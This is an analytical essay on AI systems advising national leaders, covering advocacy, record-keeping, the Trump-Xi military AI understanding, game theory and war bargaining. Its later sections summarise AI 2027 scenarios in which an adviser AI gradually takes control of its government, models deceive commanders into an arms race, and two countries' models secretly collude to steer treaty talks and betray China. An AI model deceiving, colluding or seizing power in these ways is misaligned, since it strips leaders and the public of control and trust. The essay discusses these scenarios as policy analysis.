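In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the American political scientist Alexander George proposed a way to protect disagreement. Officials with opposing views argue their cases in front of the president. A custodian, normally the national security adviser, makes sure each view gets a fair hearing but argues for none of them. By this standard, Bundy, as national security adviser, should not have argued on 20 October 1962 for an air strike. George thought the method worked only if the sides had roughly equal skill and information, the president took part, and there was enough time.

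AI could make these conditions easier to meet. A staff could have one system write the case for a blockade and another write the case for a strike, and get both within minutes. A small foreign ministry could argue on more equal terms with a large defence ministry if it had access to an equally good system.

Two copies of one model told to argue opposite sides may leave out the same fact, and neither will argue for an option that nobody has assigned. At the first meeting of the Cuban missile crisis, Rusk offered two options, a quick strike and a slow diplomatic campaign. Assigning one copy to each would have left out the blockade. A leader can also dismiss an assigned objection more easily than a sincere one, because she knows the system would have argued the other side just as fluently. The best use of AI is probably to help human objectors prepare their case. A minister who doubts a plan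 but has no staff to study it could then bring figures to the meeting.

### Records, duties and who is accountable

American law already requires presidents to keep some records of their conversations with AI. The Presidential Records Act covers material whose function is to advise or assist the president in official duties. DiNapoli thinks some of the prompts and answers would fall under it, and suggests that Congress could fund a presidential AI system on the condition that the system preserves them along with its logs.

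Good logs would let an investigator see what the president asked, what she left out, and whether a later version of the system gave different advice. They would also expose tampering that went unnoticed at the time. But they are mostly useful afterwards. DiNapoli notes that a president's deliberations with AI raise questions of executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential. The Presidential Records Act also lets a president restrict access to confidential advice for up to twelve years after leaving office. And a government system can't log a conversation on a private phone.

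A president can't legally delegate some duties. DiNapoli cites *McElrath v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court recognised that certain acts belong to the president personally, and Justice Department opinions stating that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill. The Constitution also makes the president alone commander in chief. An order that let an AI system decide when to go to war would therefore be open to serious legal challenge. DiNapoli asks the harder question of what happens if a president keeps signing the orders but defers to the machine. He cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives said they would override a decision they had planned because of AI insights. That alone is not abdication, since advice is supposed to change decisions.

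Bryson recommends that leaders always disclose where their knowledge comes from, though she offers no test for telling a president who is in control from one who merely endorses a machine's conclusion. In her own talks, she labels AI-generated images with the prompt and the name of the system. She warns that the sources a chatbot lists may not be the ones behind its answer, so somebody has to check them.

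Asking the president to explain her decision would not show whether she made it herself. Most of the specialists in the trial could justify their choices, but they used the agent's arguments to do it. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Short notes of what the president thought before she read the advice would be better evidence. If her decisions always match the advice and seldom match the notes, the advice may be excellent or she may have stopped deciding for herself. Her cabinet or the legislature would at least know to ask which.

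### What Trump and Xi agreed

After Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said that SI, or superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

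Very little of this is in writing. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions. China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. The leaders' previous summit, in September, did produce a written list, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces. It includes a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but nothing about human control. The clearest earlier commitment covers only nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use them, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported.

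Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work. Nobody has defined what counts as a "major" action or as involvement. The understanding limits delegation but not advice, so a president who approved every recommendation without reading it would comply.

The promise could still be useful if each side believed it. In the Taiwan exercise, the experts found China's intentions very hard to read once they had to consider whether a machine was making its decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh also cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which people were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. But neither government has a reliable way to check the other's promise, because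 an order that a general approved looks the same from outside as one that software issued.

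## How much would better advice change outcomes between states?

A leader who follows the advice of an excellent AI that understands her aims will still face resistance from other governments, some of which will have AI advisers too. Some people who work on AI expect superhuman advice to help give one country a huge lead over the rest, while some who study war expect much less. They disagree partly because "better AI" can mean better strategy, better weapons or better spying, and the case for a huge lead depends mostly on weapons and spying.

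### The case for a large lead

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about a race between an American AI company and a Chinese one. In one of its two endings, the American president asks a model called Safer-3 for advice on geopolitics. Safer-3 describes three strategies towards China: hold back and fall behind, race for a lead big enough to crush China, or make a deal. The president chooses the race. Two months later, the American company has a new model that is much better at politics than Bismarck.

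AI 2027 is its authors' best guess, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It describes how a country could gain a huge lead, but it isn't evidence that this will happen.

Even in the story, advice contributes little to the American lead. The company has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival, its AI agents' cyberattacks slow China's research by 40%, and its models design robots and weapons. Any competent staff could have listed Safer-3's three strategies. The president picks the one that Safer-3 warns could lead to nuclear war, yet the two governments sign a treaty within months.

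*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the fullest statement outside fiction of the view that better advice could greatly change outcomes between states. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could serve a government as a "virtual Bismarck", improving its diplomacy, military strategy, research and economic policy. If only one country had such a system, he thinks the others would be "outsmarted at every turn", like mice at war with humans. That would be close to a decisive strategic advantage, which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. But advice is only one of the four tools that worry Amodei, along with autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda.

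### A game with two targets

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time, because capable opponents learn to be unpredictable. For example, an attacker might be able to strike in the north or the south, while the defender has enough troops to guard only one. If the attacker chooses at random, even a perfectly advised defender will sometimes guard the wrong one.

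*The attacker's chance of success*

| | Defender guards the north | Defender guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attack in the south | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Suppose the defender secretly rolls a die and guards the north two times in three. The attacker's chances are then:

north: (2/3 × 0.2) + (1/3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.43

south: (2/3 × 0.6) + (1/3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.43

Against the best defence, even the best adviser can do no better here than one who tosses a coin. But if the defender always guards the north, an adviser who notices can recommend attacking the south and raise the chance of success to 60%. If the defender guards the north three times in four, attacking the south succeeds 47.5% of the time, only about four points more than against the best defence. Better advice therefore helps most when opponents make large, predictable mistakes.

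Good advice also keeps the attacker from being predictable. An attacker who always attacks the north will succeed only 20% of the time once the defender notices. Choosing the target at random, with a 5 in 12 chance of attacking the north, raises the success rate to 43% whatever the defender does.

The limit of 0.43 assumes that the attacker can't find out where the troops are. If an AI system could locate them, the attacker would always strike the unguarded target and its chance of success would be 0.7. A defender who knew about the surveillance would do best to guard the north every time, which would lower that chance to 0.6. If better weapons instead raised the attacker's chances of success against a guarded target from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.4, its overall chance could reach about 0.57 against the best defence. Both changes could give a country a large lead, but they come from spying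 and engineering, so an adviser who only reasons well about strategy can't supply them.

Real governments also have more than two options, so an adviser might find one the enemy has overlooked. Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940, when Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have encircled the attacking army. Weisiger concludes that a very advanced AI might identify "the best possible gamble", which could still fail.

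*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, suggests a way for strategic skill alone to bring a sudden advantage. Some moves look good unless one plans far enough ahead to see that they are traps. Once one side can plan further ahead than the other, it can set traps that the other can't see. For example, a general might shorten his supply line by sending everything over one bridge, which the enemy plans to destroy five moves later. A staff that can plan only four moves ahead would approve the route.

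This is a good argument, and the two-target game leaves it out because the game has only one move. But uncertainty limits how far ahead anyone can plan. If an AI system predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, a ten-step plan will go exactly as predicted only 35% of the time. The system could revise its plan as events unfolded, but the enemy could also revise its own. Planning many steps ahead probably helps most where the steps are fairly predictable, as in logistics, and least in guessing how a foreign cabinet will react to an ultimatum.

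### Nuclear weapons and political results

A country with nuclear weapons can deter an attack even if its enemy has much better advice. Suppose it has 200 weapons, and a surprise attack would have a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To raise that to 90%, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each weapon. Weisiger thinks no rational leader would take such a risk, and an honest AI adviser should advise against it.

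Amodei is less sure that deterrence would hold. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An attack on a shared system could disable many weapons at once, so the 99% figures would no longer be independent and the calculation above would be much too optimistic. He also fears that AI could help take over a country so gradually that there would never be a clear moment to retaliate. Pruet and colleagues also worry about submarines. They point out that if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, it would make a century's worth of progress in a decade.

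Nobody knows whether any of this is feasible, and Amodei admits it may not be. He is also describing new technology, so even if he is right about submarines, it doesn't follow that a "virtual Bismarck" could get around nuclear deterrence through clever diplomacy.

Weisiger expects opponents in a conventional war to adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and simple netting against drones. He thinks advanced AI would give an army a great advantage over a backward opponent but a smaller one over a modern opponent that lacked such AI. Amodei replies that defences will work only if the defender has comparably powerful AI, and that the state in the lead may keep pulling ahead because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Weisiger doesn't discuss that possibility. His case is strongest when rivals are months apart in AI development, and it would be much weaker if one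 of them had weapons that the other couldn't understand.

The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet, so Weisiger overstates the difficulty when he writes that AI would have no reliable way to reach computers kept off every outside network. Still, sabotaging one plant falls far short of leaving a whole country defenceless.

Military victory doesn't guarantee political success. The United States easily defeated the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, but it couldn't impose the kind of government it wanted. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well written, would persuade people to act against their core interests. He expects people to resist more strongly if they suspect AI propaganda.

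A good adviser could have explained these limits on force before the invasions. Some of the most valuable advice a leader gets may be not to start a war. Its value would be hard to demonstrate, since nobody would see the war it prevented.

### Intelligence and power

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, makes a broader objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He believes that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get people to work together. He points out that physicists don't run the world, and that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, not because he can outthink everyone else. Patel believes that training AI to do tasks such as coding does little to provide that authority or trust.

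He thinks intelligence matters more for whole societies than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. By analogy, AI might strengthen a country more through its firms and laboratories than by advising its president.

Patel's readers raised good objections. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Nearly all leaders are fairly intelligent, so comparing them with each other, or with physicists, makes intelligence seem less important than it is. Others said that comparisons among people may reveal little about an AI far more intelligent than any of them.

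In the reply most relevant to advisers, a reader of Patel's essay on the EA Forum argued that Trump has authority but little idea of what science and technology would let him do with it. An AI adviser doesn't need authority of its own, because the leader already has it. This is a strong answer to Patel within the leader's own government, but she has no authority over other governments and must offer or threaten something they care about. An adviser can help her use the means she has, but Bismarck would not have unified Germany by advising Luxembourg, because he needed the Prussian army.

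In the other ending of *AI 2027*, an AI system called Agent-5 instead earns trust by giving good advice. It becomes an indispensable adviser to most senior American officials, trades favours between them, and slowly takes control. According to *AI 2027*, this would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. This is a plausible way for an AI system to gain power over the government it advises, but it wouldn't make that government more powerful abroad.

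### When both sides have advisers

Suppose neither side in the two-target game starts with a good adviser. The attacker always attacks the north because it is the better target, and the defender always guards it.

| Who has a good adviser | The attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| The attacker only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.43 |

The defender's adviser offsets part of the attacker's gain, but the attacker's chance of success stays above 0.20. When both sides improve, the side that was hurt more by its own mistakes gains on balance, and here that is the attacker. A government that would attack only if its chance of success was at least 40% would not have attacked before, but would now. Good advice on both sides therefore doesn't always make war less likely.

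In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory, and a war would cost each of them the equivalent of 10% of it. If both think A has a 65% chance of winning, A should accept any share above 55%, and B should be willing to give up as much as 75%, so they could settle on any share in between.

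They may have none if they disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 80%, it will want at least 70% of the territory. If B puts A's chance at 50%, it will give up at most 60%. In general, a deal is possible only if:

A's estimate − B's estimate ≤ A's cost + B's cost

Both estimates are of A's chance of winning. Governments are often too optimistic about their own chances, so two well-calibrated AI advisers working from the same evidence could bring the estimates closer together and prevent a war.

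But governments don't have the same evidence, and they have reasons to mislead each other. Suppose both sides agree on 65%, but then A's AI system finds a flaw in B's air defences. A now puts its chance at 90% and wants at least 80% of the territory, but B will still give up only 75%. If A describes the flaw, B will fix it. If A merely claims to have a secret advantage, B may think it is bluffing. A's more accurate estimate has made war more likely. Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that a better understanding of the situation can prevent wars that start from fear but can also encourage a government to attack because it expects to win.

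Advisers with their own aims would be even worse. In the ending with Agent-5, the model convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese models make the same argument in Beijing about the United States. Both countries then build up their forces as fast as they can.

### When power is about to shift

Fearon's other main explanation for war is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal but one of them can't be trusted to keep it. Better estimates don't solve this problem.

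Suppose the disputed territory produces 1 unit of value a year for ten years, and a war would leave each side 0.1 a year worse off. B has a 60% chance of winning a war today. Next year, new weapons will give A an 80% chance. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a year, or 5 in total. If B waits, A might let it have everything this year, but from next year A could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year by fighting and would not settle for less. B would get at most 1 + (9 × 0.3) = 3.7 in total.

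B does better by attacking, even though both sides know all the numbers. Both would be better off if B kept 60% of the territory for all ten years, which would give B 6 and A 4, while A can expect only 3 from a war now. A would promise this today, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. A more accurate adviser could make things worse by warning B sooner that its power was about to decline.

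AI itself could cause such a shift. Pruet and colleagues compare a world in which AI gradually becomes more useful with one in which it suddenly gives the leading country a decisive advantage. The country that is behind can safely wait in the first world, but in the second it has a much stronger reason to attack the leader's AI programme before the leader gains that advantage. In *AI 2027*, China considers war for this reason when it can't get a mutual slowdown.

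Weisiger thinks military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. A belief in sudden dominance could therefore be dangerous even if it is wrong. An AI adviser trained on thousands of such claims might repeat them.

Slow adoption makes a sudden shift less likely. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* estimates that the best American models are three to seven months ahead of Chinese open-source ones, and argues that this gap is militarily meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Advice can reach a leader much faster than new weapons can reach an army, but the leader still needs diplomats and soldiers to carry it out. A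 few months' lead in advice therefore probably wouldn't help much either, unless a crisis occurred during those months.

### Using AI to reach agreements

AI could help with some of the problems Fearon identified, perhaps most easily with disputes over something that neither side can divide, such as a holy city. Fearon thought these disputes rarely caused wars by themselves, because governments can usually offer something else in exchange. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States offered to remove its missiles from Turkey. An AI adviser could search through thousands of possible exchanges and show a leader the few that both sides might accept.

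Secrets are harder to deal with, but two governments could let a jointly built AI system inspect their forces and report only whether each was keeping to an agreed limit. The system would have to examine the forces itself, since each government would have a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its weaknesses. Each would also need to be sure that the other couldn't tamper with the system or extract the data it had collected.

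*AI 2027* also describes the most ambitious answer to the commitment problem. The two countries design a new AI system whose overriding goal is to enforce their treaty, then gradually replace their computer chips with ones that can run only that system. If one country broke the treaty after replacing 30% of its chips, it would have to fight the AI running on those chips as well as its rival. This would let governments make promises they can't credibly make today.

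It would also require them to know that the system's real goal was the treaty. In the story, the published treaty is a decoy. The Chinese model has secretly agreed with the American one to betray China, and the treaty system enforces that bargain. The Chinese leaders discover the betrayal only just before a coup removes them. The human negotiators had used earpieces and laptops to get advice from the models, and in practice the models steered both sides of the talks. Mazarr points to evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people leave difficult thinking to AI, so tired negotiators might well rely on it this much.

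Kokotajlo's team has since proposed an agreement that would start before AI became so powerful. Under their *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the United States and China would agree to prevent a runaway increase in AI capabilities and would delay superintelligence until 2040. The team wants AI companies to be open about everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can "check the AI company's homework", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

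A verified slowdown would address the commitment problem directly, because neither country would expect the other to pull far ahead. Verifying it would be difficult. Inspectors could easily check that chips are switched off, but leaving them off would be very expensive, and each side would suspect the other of hiding some. Devices attached to the chips could report what they were computing, if engineers could make the devices tamper-proof. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the models predict with high confidence that such a scheme could work, but the governments do nothing at first because neither wants to be seen giving in.

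Pruet and colleagues list whether AI will become better than people at strategy and negotiation as an open question. They interviewed security leaders and other experts, including the former national security adviser H.R. McMaster, and none was confident of predicting how AI will affect international security. Their paper comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in governments taking AI seriously, but it mostly calls for research. Governments could start with a low-stakes trial, such as a joint system that counts troops near a border alongside human inspectors.
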